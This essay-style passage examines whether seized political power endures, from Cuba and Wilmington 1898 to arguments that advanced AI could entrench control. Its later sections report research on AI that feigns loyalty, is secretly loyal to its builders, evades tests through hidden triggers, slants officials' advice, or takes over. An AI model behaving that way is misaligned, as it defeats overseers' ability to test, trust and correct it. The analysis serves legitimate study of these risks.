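After Soviet aid ended, the Cuban economy shrank by about a third between 1990 and 1993. No senior party leaders defected, and the army did not intervene. In July 2021 people protested in dozens of towns. Police made more than a thousand arrests, and there was no organisation to keep the protests going.

The regime came under heavier pressure in 2026, when the United States cut off Cuba's oil after American forces captured Maduro. WTOP News' *What to know about the deepening economic and political turmoil in Cuba* (2026) describes cancelled operations, rationed petrol and an American government that wanted President Miguel Díaz-Canel to leave. He refused to resign, according to Semafor's *Cuba leader says he will not step down*. The Rio Times' *Cuba Leader Says People Want Fewer Blackouts* (2026), published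 in November, shows him still president and promising that a programme of 176 reforms would bring relief. At the end of that month, when the regime was almost 68 years old, *Cuba, una isla apagada entre dos élites que negocian al filo* (Garbey, 2026) described a government trying to placate Donald Trump and a population enduring constant power cuts with resignation and fear.

Soviet support partly explains why the Cuban regime lasted through its early decades. The Soviet Union armed and subsidised Cuba, and during the missile crisis of 1962 it obtained an American promise not to invade. The Cuban leadership's unity since 1991 is stronger evidence for the theory, because it continued without Soviet support.

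### The Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian communists led by Pol Pot, were even more radical. They captured Phnom Penh on 17 April 1975, emptied the cities, abolished money and forced almost everyone to work in rural collectives. Between 1.5 and 2 million people, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the population, were executed or died of hunger or disease.

No domestic movement could have overthrown the Khmer Rouge, but they raided villages across the border in Vietnam, which had one of the largest and most experienced armies in the world. Vietnam invaded on 25 December 1978 and took Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979, ending the regime after less than four years.

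Levitsky and Way regard the Khmer Rouge leadership as cohesive because Pol Pot could purge it without causing a split. Ieng Sary, the former foreign minister, admitted years later that the leaders had invented the conspiracies they used to justify the purges. Pol Pot's 1978 purge of eastern Cambodia makes Levitsky and Way's reading doubtful, because it drove some of the region's commanders to flee to Vietnam, and their theory predicts that such defections will be rare. One of these commanders, Heng Samrin, became head of the government that Vietnam installed.

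The other revolutionary regimes that lost early wars were in Finland (1918), Hungary (1919) and Afghanistan, where the Taliban fell in 2001 and returned to power twenty years later. All four were small states exposed to invasion, but so was Cuba. Levitsky and Way acknowledge that they have too few cases to say when radicalism will be fatal. Their theory explains the survivors' strength well, but it would have been of limited help in 1959 in predicting whether Castro's regime would survive.

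### The American South after Reconstruction

Fraud and violence can also keep a group in power in a country that holds regular elections. After the American Civil War, constitutional amendments made former slaves citizens and barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. Black men voted in large numbers across the South during Reconstruction, when federal troops protected the new state governments. White Democrats retook those governments in the 1870s through real votes, false counts and armed attacks. In 1877 President Rutherford Hayes withdrew the last soldiers guarding Republican statehouses.

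Black men kept voting in many places for another twenty years. In North Carolina, Republicans, many of them black, allied with the Populists, a party of discontented farmers. Together they won the legislature in 1894 and the governorship in 1896. Wilmington, then the state's largest city, had a black majority and a racially mixed government.

Democrats recaptured North Carolina's legislature on 8 November 1898, after armed men known as Red Shirts had frightened voters away and officials had stuffed ballot boxes. Wilmington's city offices were not up for election that day. Two days later Alfred Moore Waddell, a former congressman, led a white crowd that burned the office of the city's black newspaper, and gunmen then killed black residents in the streets. Nobody made a reliable count of the dead, but estimates start at about 14, and many are 60 or more. The same afternoon armed men forced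 the mayor, aldermen and police chief to resign, and Waddell became mayor. Historians usually call it a coup, although Waddell held no office when it began. More than 2,000 black residents left the city.

Waddell's supporters could still have lost a later election. Democrats across the South guarded against such losses by changing who could vote. Mississippi adopted a new constitution in 1890, South Carolina in 1895, Louisiana in 1898, Alabama in 1901 and Virginia in 1902, and North Carolina amended its own in 1900. The usual devices were a poll tax, which people had to pay before voting, and a literacy test, which local registrars marked as they liked. Louisiana and North Carolina exempted men from the literacy test if their fathers or grandfathers had been able to vote before 1867, which allowed illiterate white men to vote. None of these rules mentioned race, because the federal constitution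 banned racial limits on voting.

The number of registered black voters in Louisiana fell immediately, from about 130,000 at the start of 1897 to about 5,300 in 1900 and 1,342 in 1904. White registration also fell, from about 164,000 to 125,000 by 1900, because many poor white men could not meet the new conditions either. Turnout in presidential elections across the South dropped from about 64% in 1888 to under 30% in 1904.

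Most white southerners supported the system or put up with it. Landlords and employers could ruin a black man who tried to register, and mobs could kill him with little fear of punishment. But the federal government could have stopped this and chose not to. In 1890 the House of Representatives passed a bill for federal supervision of elections, but the Senate never passed it. President William McKinley did nothing about Wilmington, although black residents wrote to him asking for help. In 1898 the Supreme Court upheld Mississippi's rules. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), an Alabama case, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if most white people there meant to keep black men from voting, a court order would achieve nothing, and that relief had to come from the state or Congress.

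Congress was unlikely to end disfranchisement in the South, partly because disfranchisement helped southern politicians hold power there. The southern states received House seats according to their whole population, including the people they kept from voting. Their senators faced little competition at home, which helped them serve for decades and chair important committees. They used filibusters to kill civil rights bills.

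Years of black protest and litigation pushed national politicians to stop tolerating the system, and it broke down. The Voting Rights Act of August 1965 suspended literacy tests in most of the South and allowed federal officials to register voters. In Mississippi, the share of eligible black adults registered to vote rose from under 7% before the act to almost 60% in 1967. Arkansas and Florida elected Republican governors in 1966, their first since Reconstruction. One-party rule maintained by excluding voters had lasted 75 years, counting from Mississippi's constitution, or 67, counting from the Wilmington coup.

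Unlike most usurpers, these governments belonged to a larger country that protected them from foreign enemies, and for most of the period no stronger power wanted to remove them. Their survival therefore shows how long fraud and violence can keep a government in power when outsiders who could intervene choose not to. It is weaker evidence about a general who has to hold a whole country by himself.

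### Does legitimacy matter less than people think?

In 1900 black people outnumbered white people in Mississippi and South Carolina. A government there could last for generations even if most of its subjects didn't believe in its right to rule, as long as those who did controlled the guns and the elections.

The political theorist Xavier Márquez argues more generally in *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy* (2016) that people obey for many reasons, including fear, profit, habit and the difficulty of coordinating a refusal. Scholars who say that a regime survived because it was "legitimate" often lump these reasons together. The explanation can also become circular, as Rothbard's did, if the only evidence that people believe in the regime is that they obey it. Márquez would rather drop the word and describe the mechanism at work in each case.

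He has also compared how long different forms of rule survive, using data on independent countries from 1800 to 2010. Few kinds of government outlived a generation, whatever their claim to authority. Half of all periods of competitive elections ended within about 17 years, and half of all undemocratic periods within about 23. For hereditary monarchies, the figure was about 32 years.

The figures are weaker evidence that seized power lasts than they appear to be. Márquez counts an undemocratic period as continuing until a country holds competitive elections, even if one junta overthrows another every few years. These periods also include the reigns of kings who inherited their thrones lawfully, as well as those of usurpers. A form of government is also only a rough guide to what people believe, since subjects may love one monarch and hate the next.

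His argument about mechanisms is more persuasive. It rules out any simple claim that a ruler will fall because most people think he has no right to govern, but it does not show that the beliefs of those who carry out a ruler's orders are unimportant. Castro's officers had fought for the revolution and thought of the regime as theirs. That is legitimacy in the descriptive sense, although only a small part of the population needed to share their view.

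### The seizures that failed

An argument from William the Conqueror and Castro has to account for the usurpers who lost power quickly and were forgotten. This objection applies especially to Hume's claim about how governments begin. Suppose that 960 of 1,000 new governments begin by force and 40 by consent, and that 5% of the first group and 20% of the second last a century. Then 48 governments founded on force would survive, along with 8 founded on consent. A historian would find that 86% of old governments had violent origins, even though those governments had been only a quarter as likely to survive. Hume could therefore be right about how governments begin without showing that seized power lasts as long as any other.

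Levitsky and Way started from a list of 355 autocracies since 1900 instead of picking famous revolutions. The list leaves out governments that fell before the end of their first calendar year, so they also checked 219 autocratic leaders who had held power for less than a year. They found only two revolutionary governments to add, in Finland and Hungary.

Their strict definition yields twenty cases and still leaves out many failures, including Grau's government of 1933. Clarke defines revolution more broadly, as any overthrow of a regime by large numbers of ordinary people, and counts 123 between 1900 and 2015. In 22 of them, members of the old regime fought their way back to power within ten years. Seventeen of those 22 revolutionary governments, including Grau's, had no armed force of their own.

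Even Clarke's list includes only revolutions that succeeded, so the guerrillas on it had already beaten a regular army. They may have been unusually disciplined long before they governed. War after the revolution could filter out weak regimes in the same way.

Cuba's army grew sixtyfold under the threat of invasion, which suggests that this kind of filtering is not the whole explanation. Bolivia's revolutionaries, by contrast, avoided the war that might have destroyed them and survived their dangerous first years, but their own army later overthrew them.

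## The view that advanced AI would make seized control last

The advantages that Levitsky and Way find in revolutionary regimes fade as one generation replaces another. A ruler whose officials never died or changed their minds would avoid this problem. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make such officials possible. By AGI they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

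Finnveden and his colleagues conclude that a dominant institution run by AI systems could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. First, with AGI, people could store a detailed set of values for a very long time without losing any of it. Second, they could build AI systems that competently pursue those values. Third, if an institution run by such systems already dominated the world, it could stop anyone from overthrowing it.

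The values could be almost anything, including democracy, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a religion, or whatever a particular group of people would have wanted. The argument does not depend on how the institution gained its power. The paper often describes the world's major powers agreeing to set it up, but a usurper who somehow reached the same position could use the same methods. If the argument is right, a violent or fraudulent origin would matter very little once he held that position.

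They mostly claim that this is feasible and say much less about whether it is likely. They regard the first and third steps as solid but are less sure of the second, because they cannot identify and rule out everything that might change an AI system's aims. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could do so just by stagnating. Leaving aside interference from aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for trillions of years, and they consider a probability of at least 20% fairly well supported.

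### The causes of collapse that AI might remove

Finnveden and his colleagues list four things that have brought governments down or changed their direction, and explain how each might stop mattering.

| Past cause | Example | How it might stop mattering |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
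| Ageing and death | A dictator's successor has different views | AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
| New technology that favours new values | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | Inventions run out, or the rulers are too far ahead for them to matter |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or let it happen | Loyal AI systems replace the soldiers and overpower any rebels |

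The list supports the modest conclusion that the collapse of past governments is weak evidence that future ones must collapse too. But not all the remedies are technological. Foreign enemies disappear only if someone unites the world, and AGI does not guarantee that.

Removing one cause may also achieve little while others, such as military defeat and coups, remain. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and his colleagues, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if he did not age.

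### How low the yearly risk would have to be

If a government's yearly risk of breakdown is constant, that risk must be about 0.00007% for the government to have an even chance of lasting a million years. This is about 14,000 times lower than 1%, roughly the lowest yearly rate of breakdown in the calm decades before the First World War. No government has lasted long enough to show that such a low rate is achievable, so the case for it has to rest on reasoning about the technology.

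*Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts control that lasts for centuries as lock-in, which is a much less demanding standard. An even chance of lasting a thousand years requires an annual hazard of about 0.07%, only 14 times lower than 1%.

Over a million years, even natural disasters matter. Finnveden and his colleagues cite an estimate that asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of wiping out humanity or causing a collapse from which it never recovers. If this were the only risk a government faced, it would have about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. The researchers think a civilisation of machines would be much hardier, because diseases would not affect it and it could run on nuclear power or stored energy if dust blocked out the sun for several years.

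A ruler would not need to reduce the risk this far at the start. William MacAskill, a philosopher, argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a government secure for ten years could use them to make itself secure for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods would add up to more than a million years. A government with a 90% chance of surviving each period would have only a 17% chance of surviving all seventeen. But if its risk of failure began at 10% and halved each period, it would have about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. The strategy therefore works only if the ruler becomes safer faster than new dangers arise.

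The economist Robin Hanson objected in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that a power dominating Earth would still face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so its control cannot be assumed to last forever. This is a good reason to doubt claims about trillions of years, but it does not rule out control lasting a million years.

### Storing values without errors

Writing preserves what a ruler said but not what he would have said about situations he never considered. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology invented last year. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest that an AI system could learn a ruler's aims in great detail and keep answering such questions after his death. If scientists learned to reproduce a human brain in software, a copy of the ruler could answer them. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander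 Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution.

Digital storage is reliable because computers can compare several copies and correct the errors. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a digit that is either 0 or 1, and accepts the value most of them show. Each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies fail (probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99) or if all three fail (0.01³), so the chance of error is about 0.03%. With five copies it is about 0.001%, and with thirteen about one in 60 billion.

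The computer also has to keep repairing the copies. If each copy had a 1% chance of going wrong every year and none were repaired, about half would be wrong after 69 years, and a majority vote would be right only about half the time. The same method can protect calculations. Several machines carry out each step, and the most common answer becomes the input for the next.

Adding copies does not reduce the risk from errors that all the copies share. If the original digit was wrong, every copy will contain the same mistake. If there is a 0.1% chance that a software fault corrupts every copy together, the overall risk cannot fall below 0.1%, no matter how many copies there are.

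Finnveden and his colleagues treat errors as independent only when they are small hardware faults. A meteor that hits a computer can destroy everything stored there, so they would spread copies around the world. This works well against earthquakes and fires, but it doesn't help if the founder's values contain a mistake, because every site will preserve it. A hacker might also exploit the same weakness at every site, and they name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about attacks on a dominant institution.

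### Why an AI system's aims might still drift

Error correction makes a program run as written, but the program can still learn something that changes its goals. An AI system that governs a country has to keep learning. If engineers could keep its goals separate from the rest of its thinking, new facts might not change those goals. But human values seem to consist of many habits and intuitions that experience can alter, and the same may be true of AGI.

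The meaning of a goal can also become unclear. Suppose a usurper orders his AI systems to protect "the nation". Two centuries later the country has merged with a neighbour, and many of its inhabitants are digital minds. The systems have to decide who now counts as part of the nation. Checking the stored order can confirm that its wording hasn't changed, but not that the systems still apply it as he intended.

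To limit drift, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. A system reset every day would have only a day to drift, but it would also lose what it had learned the day before, which is a serious handicap in research or diplomacy. Finnveden and his colleagues would let some systems gain experience but have less experienced copies supervise them. For an important decision, the institution could run several copies of the original, give each the evidence in a different order, and check whether they agree.

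The other main remedy is re-testing. Supervisors could put a copy of an AI general through a simulated coup attempt and see whether it reports the plotters. They could also examine its internal computations for worrying signs, such as an attempt to work out whether the coup is real, perhaps so that it can behave differently in a test.

Resets and tests could fail in several ways. A fresh copy knows nothing about the present, so something has to brief it, and the facts it needs may be the ones that changed its predecessor's mind. Whoever chooses those facts also influences what the copy decides. Finnveden and his colleagues would let the copies advise on how to brief one another. They think this would make the process less arbitrary but might not make it fully reliable. Every reset would also restore any flaw in the original model.

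Testers can check only the situations they can create. Multiplying two enormous prime numbers is easy, but finding them from their product alone can be practically impossible. An AI system could therefore behave well until somebody showed it the two prime factors of a particular number, which it could check instantly but its testers had no practical way to find. A more ordinary difficulty is that simulating twenty years of experience may be too expensive. The paper proposes watching a system closely whenever it meets something new and using tools that reveal its reasoning, but admits that future systems may be hard to interpret.

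A sufficiently cautious institution could instead avoid whatever caused trouble, by banning certain philosophical questions or by stopping technological progress altogether so that new dilemmas seldom arose. With all these options, Finnveden and his colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. However, stopping progress would be very dangerous for a government whose foreign rivals kept developing new technology.

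### Keeping everyone else from interfering

Finnveden and his colleagues assume an institution that tries to stay in control, has military and economic power that nobody can contest, and can produce as many loyal AI systems as it needs. Gene Sharp's advice to withhold cooperation would not work against it, because AI systems would supply its energy, run its factories and command its forces. Its opponents would have to attack it, and Finnveden and his colleagues argue that it would have the resources to watch them all.

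Their figures show how much this depends on technological progress. In 2022, eight advanced AI chips rented for about $10 an hour and together did perhaps as much computing as a human brain. At that price, assigning a full-time AI observer to each of the world's 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. After ten years, the observers would still cost slightly more than today's world output at the slower rate of decline, but only about 2% of it at the faster rate.

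The authors also expect AGI to make the world much richer, and they doubt that the institution would need to watch everybody. It might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it did not control. They are less sure about this, because it is easier to show that total surveillance would be enough than to work out the minimum.

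### AI-enabled coups

*AGI and Lock-in* assumes that somebody already dominates the world. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a small group might seize a state in the first place. The AI it discusses would surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The few people with access to the most capable systems could use them to gain power over everyone else, and some systems might be secretly loyal to the people who built them.

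In one scenario, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first if the two conflict. The robots may then follow his illegal orders, including orders to help him stage a coup.

Small groups can already seize governments without AI. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar points out that only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such plots succeed when the rest of the army doesn't intervene. AI would make a bigger difference afterwards, when the usurper has to govern. Davidson and his colleagues argue that advanced AI could replace everyone he now depends on, even his closest allies, so he could do as he liked.

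They say the risk of such a coup does not depend on whether humans can build aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the aims its designers or owners intend, good or bad. A usurper might succeed with systems that only pretended to be loyal, but he would need aligned AI to keep control, because those systems could later seize power for themselves. The authors think he could potentially stay in power indefinitely if he had aligned AI. They add that a coup in the country leading AI development could eventually give its leaders control over the rest of the world.

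MacAskill and Moorhouse describe other ways for a regime to entrench itself. AI might identify dissenters through surveillance and reliable lie detection. It might also enforce treaties that neither side could escape, or help people prevent later arguments from changing their own or their children's beliefs.

MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems, whose makers will choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator's subjects could then sincerely support him because somebody had designed them to. Hume thought a usurper had to wait generations for people to accept him, but this dictator would have legitimacy in the descriptive sense without that wait.

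### Concentration without a coup

Hadshar thinks a small group could end up making all the important decisions even if nobody staged a coup. In her main illustration, an invented American company called Apex AI automates its own research in 2029. The government, afraid of China, puts the country's AI development under a council of officials and company executives, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president tries to block a merger between Apex and its main competitor, but gives up when the council's AI systems forecast economic disaster. Those systems run on Apex's technology and are subtly biased towards the company. By 2035 similar nudges determine the outcome of every major question, and most people notice nothing wrong because they also get their news and advice through AI.

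This outcome has economic causes as well as political ones. Roughly half of the world's output now pays for human labour. If AI did most of that work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and governments would depend on a few companies for revenue instead of on millions of taxpayers. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, Hadshar compared this to oil-rich autocracies, where rulers can neglect citizens because they do not need their taxes. She expects Americans to keep the vote, but biased AI systems might help parties choose the candidates. Those candidates would compete by offering larger state payments, while a few oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment.

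Not all of this would be an illegitimate seizure of power, since a company that grows rich by selling useful products and lobbies openly has not used force or fraud. Apex's executives have used fraud, because their systems secretly slant the advice that officials rely on. In practice it could be very hard to tell lawful influence from fraud, and people who are unsure whether anyone has seized power have little reason to unite in opposition. Tucker's argument about stolen elections suggests that this uncertainty could help the new rulers, since millions of people would not all learn on the same day that somebody had wronged them.

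Hadshar expects such concentration of power to be hard to reverse. Strikes would achieve little if nobody needed human workers, and AI systems could preserve a leader's values after his death. If one power controlled the world, it would have no rivals to defeat it. She acknowledges that AI-enforced agreements between several powers might have a similar effect but may not be technically possible.

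Hadshar also gives good reasons why power might stay dispersed. AI may improve less than people expect, or competing companies may keep up with the leader. Existing laws may prevent extreme concentration, and almost everyone, including most people who are powerful today, would lose from it. Even a country with a large lead would struggle to outgrow the rest of the world. It would have to start with more than half the world's output, stop its technology from spreading and give up some gains from trade. She thinks the danger is likely enough to be very worrying but far from certain.

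### From possible to likely

Finnveden and his colleagues offer one general argument that some kind of lock-in will eventually happen. If the world has a fixed chance each year of entering a condition it never leaves, the chance that it has done so grows over time. At 0.1% a year, it would reach 63% within a thousand years. The reasoning is sound if such conditions exist and the yearly chance stays the same, but it does not show that a usurper would benefit, because a stable democracy would also count as lock-in.

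MacAskill goes further in a 2025 essay, calling lasting effects from events in our lifetimes "reasonably likely". He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in" because "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can escape. In the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course but never do. He also cares much more about whether values persist than whether a particular person or regime does. He suggests, for example, that some ideas of America's founders could last for an extremely long time if the United States built them into institutions enforced by AI. A usurper's values could outlive him and his regime in the same way.

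MacAskill's main reason is that AGI will probably arrive this century and may greatly speed up technological progress. Even a small lead could then become overwhelming. Leaders would have strong reasons to secure themselves against new weapons and ideologies, and a ruler who expected to live indefinitely would gain much more from staying in power. He adds that people have often tried to entrench their beliefs, as in the medieval crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and Pol Pot's purges in Cambodia.

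These examples are good evidence that people will try, but weaker evidence that they will succeed. The Cathars disappeared, but Pol Pot's regime fell within four years. MacAskill would reply that Pol Pot had neither loyal machines nor control of the world. The case for very long rule therefore rests almost entirely on what future technology could do, and history provides little evidence about that.

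### What the argument assumes

The first assumption is that a ruler can get aligned AI. Finnveden and his colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but they think solving an easier version of the problem would be enough for lock-in. Human-level systems would suffice, and a dominant institution could spend years studying them because it could ban competitors from using anything more dangerous. But a usurper would probably need powerful AI to become dominant, so he might have to trust systems built in a hurry, before he had time to study them carefully. If he chose badly, Finnveden and his colleagues expect that misaligned AI would take over, and the AI, rather than the usurper, might then hold very durable control.

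The argument also assumes uncontested dominance, which is much more than control of one country's government, even if the country is large. MacAskill allows that several powers could survive instead if defending territory became much easier than attacking it, and that each might then rule its own share indefinitely. But he notes that earlier periods of strong defence, such as the eras of castles and trenches, ended when somebody invented a better way to attack.

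Finally, someone has to want the seized control to be permanent. Finnveden and his colleagues believe that some past dictators wanted this, and a group might also want it to prevent a future it considered terrible. But if a ruler's AI systems always obey him, the regime's goals can change whenever he changes his mind. To make those goals permanent, he would have to build systems that would refuse his later orders, which would mean giving up some of the power he had seized. Finnveden and his colleagues concede that almost nobody may be willing to create an institution whose goal they could not later change.

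## The view that AI control would be unreliable and short-lived

Critics who study present-day dictatorships doubt that a ruler would ever have the dominance and the obedient AI that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes. They expect his AI systems to accuse the wrong people and learn from misleading data, and some think the systems could end up controlling him.

### False alarms and missed plotters

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) describe what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A system that searches for dissidents estimates how risky each person is, and the ruler has to decide how high an estimate counts as suspicious. If he sets this threshold low, his police will harass many innocent people, who then have a new reason to hate him. If he sets it high, real opponents escape notice and can organise.

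Suppose 1,000 of a country's 10 million people are plotting against the ruler. At a low threshold, the system catches 95% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It flags 950 plotters and about 50,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in fifty of the people flagged is a plotter. At a stricter threshold, the system catches only 40% of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. This reduces the false alarms to about 1,000 but leaves 600 plotters undetected.

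Anastasopoulos and Lian think that better engineering will not remove this problem. Plotters are so rare that even a tiny error rate among everyone else produces many false alarms. Police officers can check each alarm, but then cases pile up and the system loses the speed that made it attractive.

People also change their behaviour once they know what the police are looking for. They invent slang, leave their phones at home and move from public posts to private chats, so a model trained on their old behaviour soon goes out of date. Officials distort the data too. Local officials have a reason to hide incidents if their promotion depends on calm, or to exaggerate them if their superiors demand vigilance.

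Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the problem when they write that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events". The result depends on the two error rates, and better systems can lower both. Suppose the police run a second check, using different evidence, on everyone the first check flags. If the second check is just as accurate as the first and their mistakes are independent, about 900 plotters and only 250 innocent people will remain flagged.

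| Method (invented figures) | Plotters caught | Plotters missed | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 950 | 50 | about 50,000 |
| Strict threshold | 400 | 600 | about 1,000 |
| Two independent checks at the low threshold | about 900 | about 100 | about 250 |

In practice the mistakes would overlap. A plotter's innocent brother may live at the same address and have many of the same friends, so both checks could flag him. The gain would therefore be smaller than in the table, but an AI system that could read a suspect's messages as carefully as a good detective would still clear many people.

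Some rulers could also have enough officers to investigate the false alarms. If each of the 50,000 cases took an officer ten working days, about 2,000 officers could clear the list in a year. In Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari says Communist Romania's secret police had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers. But if the system produced a new list of the same length every month, the work would take about 24,000 officers.

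A brutal enough ruler could skip the investigations and detain everyone on the list, about 0.5% of the population in this example. This might frighten the rest into obedience, or it might teach them that obedience does not keep them safe, so they have less to lose by resisting.

People close to the ruler get much less protection from this arithmetic. Suppose 10 of his 500 senior officers are plotting. At the same low threshold, the system would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag only two or three others. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is far more reliable when the state already has a suspect than when it must search a whole population. A ruler who fears a coup has fairly few people to watch, so their argument better explains why he might miss a popular uprising than why he might miss a conspiracy among his generals.

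### The evidence from China and Iran

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is the Health Code, which Chinese authorities used during the Covid pandemic. It gave each person a green, yellow or red code, and a change of colour could stop someone from travelling or leaving home. Some people had to quarantine because of false alarms, with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. In 2022, after a corruption scandal at rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest.

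As public anger grew, banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing in October 2022, and in November people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns. On 7 December the government dropped many of its restrictions. It also detained or pressured some protesters and suppressed discussion of the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "threshold whiplash" for this pattern, in which the state tightens control until people resist, then abruptly loosens it and tries to repair the damage.

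The episode is good evidence that automated control can be clumsy and make people angry, but weak evidence that it shortens a regime's life. Much of the anger was about the lockdowns themselves, which an error-free system would have enforced just as strictly. If the reports are right, the officials in Henan misused the codes on purpose, so that case does not show a mistaken prediction. The Communist Party also stayed in power, and its sudden retreat could equally be a sign that it can correct a dangerous policy in time.

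Since March 2022 Chinese regulators have also required large platforms to file details of any recommendation system that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Anastasopoulos and Lian see these filings as a record of a continual struggle over how much error the state can tolerate. The requirement shows that Beijing wants to supervise the settings, but not how often officials have changed a threshold because of public anger.

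Iran's government installed cameras to identify women who broke its dress code, but many women went on defying it. In January 2026 people protested in all 31 provinces. The cameras did not prevent this uprising, but the government survived it. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that it did so through extreme violence, which may have killed more than 30,000 people, and not through its technology.

Surveillance works partly because people believe it is everywhere. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate at any moment. People censor themselves because somebody might be watching. If they see the system make obvious mistakes, they may lose their fear, and a ruler who relied on that fear could then face many opponents at once. This is a real danger for a government whose tools are weaker than it claims,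 but a ruler with much better tools would have less need to bluff.

In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) reach a mixed verdict on digital control. The China Dissent Monitor, which counts protests, has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent even as digital control has deepened. People are still angry about unpaid wages and seized land when censors delete their complaints. But a rising count does not show that the Chinese Communist Party is in danger, and Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be preventing other protests. They also think digital control is working in Xinjiang as the authorities intended.

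Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to help aspiring autocrats more than established ones, because a government without an existing surveillance network can now buy cameras and software as a package. China, by contrast, added its digital tools to a network of neighbourhood committees and local police that had taken decades to build. If Hume was right that a usurper is most vulnerable at the start, AI could help him most in that period.

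### What frightened people hide

A ruler may also lack the information he needs to train his systems. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described the underlying problem, the dictator's dilemma, in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more a dictator can hurt people, the more reason they have to pretend to support him and the less he can learn from their praise, so he does not know how many enemies he has.

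This ignorance is dangerous for dictators because hidden anger can spread quickly once people stop hiding it. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) gives East Germany in 1989 and Tunisia before the Arab Spring as examples. Dictators try to limit the problem by inviting petitions or running opinion polls that only officials may read, so that they can learn what people think without the public learning it too.

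Harari argued in 2018 that machine learning might make concentrating all information in one place a decisive advantage for dictatorships, when it had been their main handicap in the twentieth century. Farrell and two co-authors disagreed, because officials falsify data that affects their careers and a computer trained on false data will repeat the errors.

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a related idea, which he called the "digital dictator's dilemma". In the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, he argues that repression spoils the data AI learns from. If people go to prison for posting demands that the leader resign, few others will post them, and a censorship program will have few examples to learn from. It will then perform worst in a crisis, when thousands of people suddenly write what they had been afraid to write before.

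Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a model that a Chinese social-media company used to score how politically sensitive posts were. He found that AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression, especially during crises. As Farrell explains, adding more censored data hardly helped. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where the Chinese state could not delete them, improved accuracy significantly. A dictator's censors may therefore depend on free speech in other countries. Yang reported the same main results in a later version, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

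His starting point, that people hide their views, has some support. In *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey of Chinese social-media users, 90.4% of 523 respondents admitted to at least some self-censorship. The true figure could be higher, since a frightened person might also hide that he censors himself.

Foreign data only partly solves the problem. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Law (2026) points out that people in China use puns and coded phrases that seldom appear on Western platforms. Foreign workers may not understand them, so companies still need human censors to judge doubtful posts. Law suggests that Chinese people use plain language on foreign platforms to avoid teaching the censors their codes.

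But Law also describes how fast the censors can catch up. In September 2025 a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion of the remarks surged on Chinese social media before the authorities suppressed it. One user found that a private joke about immortality had disappeared from his phone and never reached his colleague. People could discuss the new subject for a short time, but the censors did not need years of examples to start blocking it.

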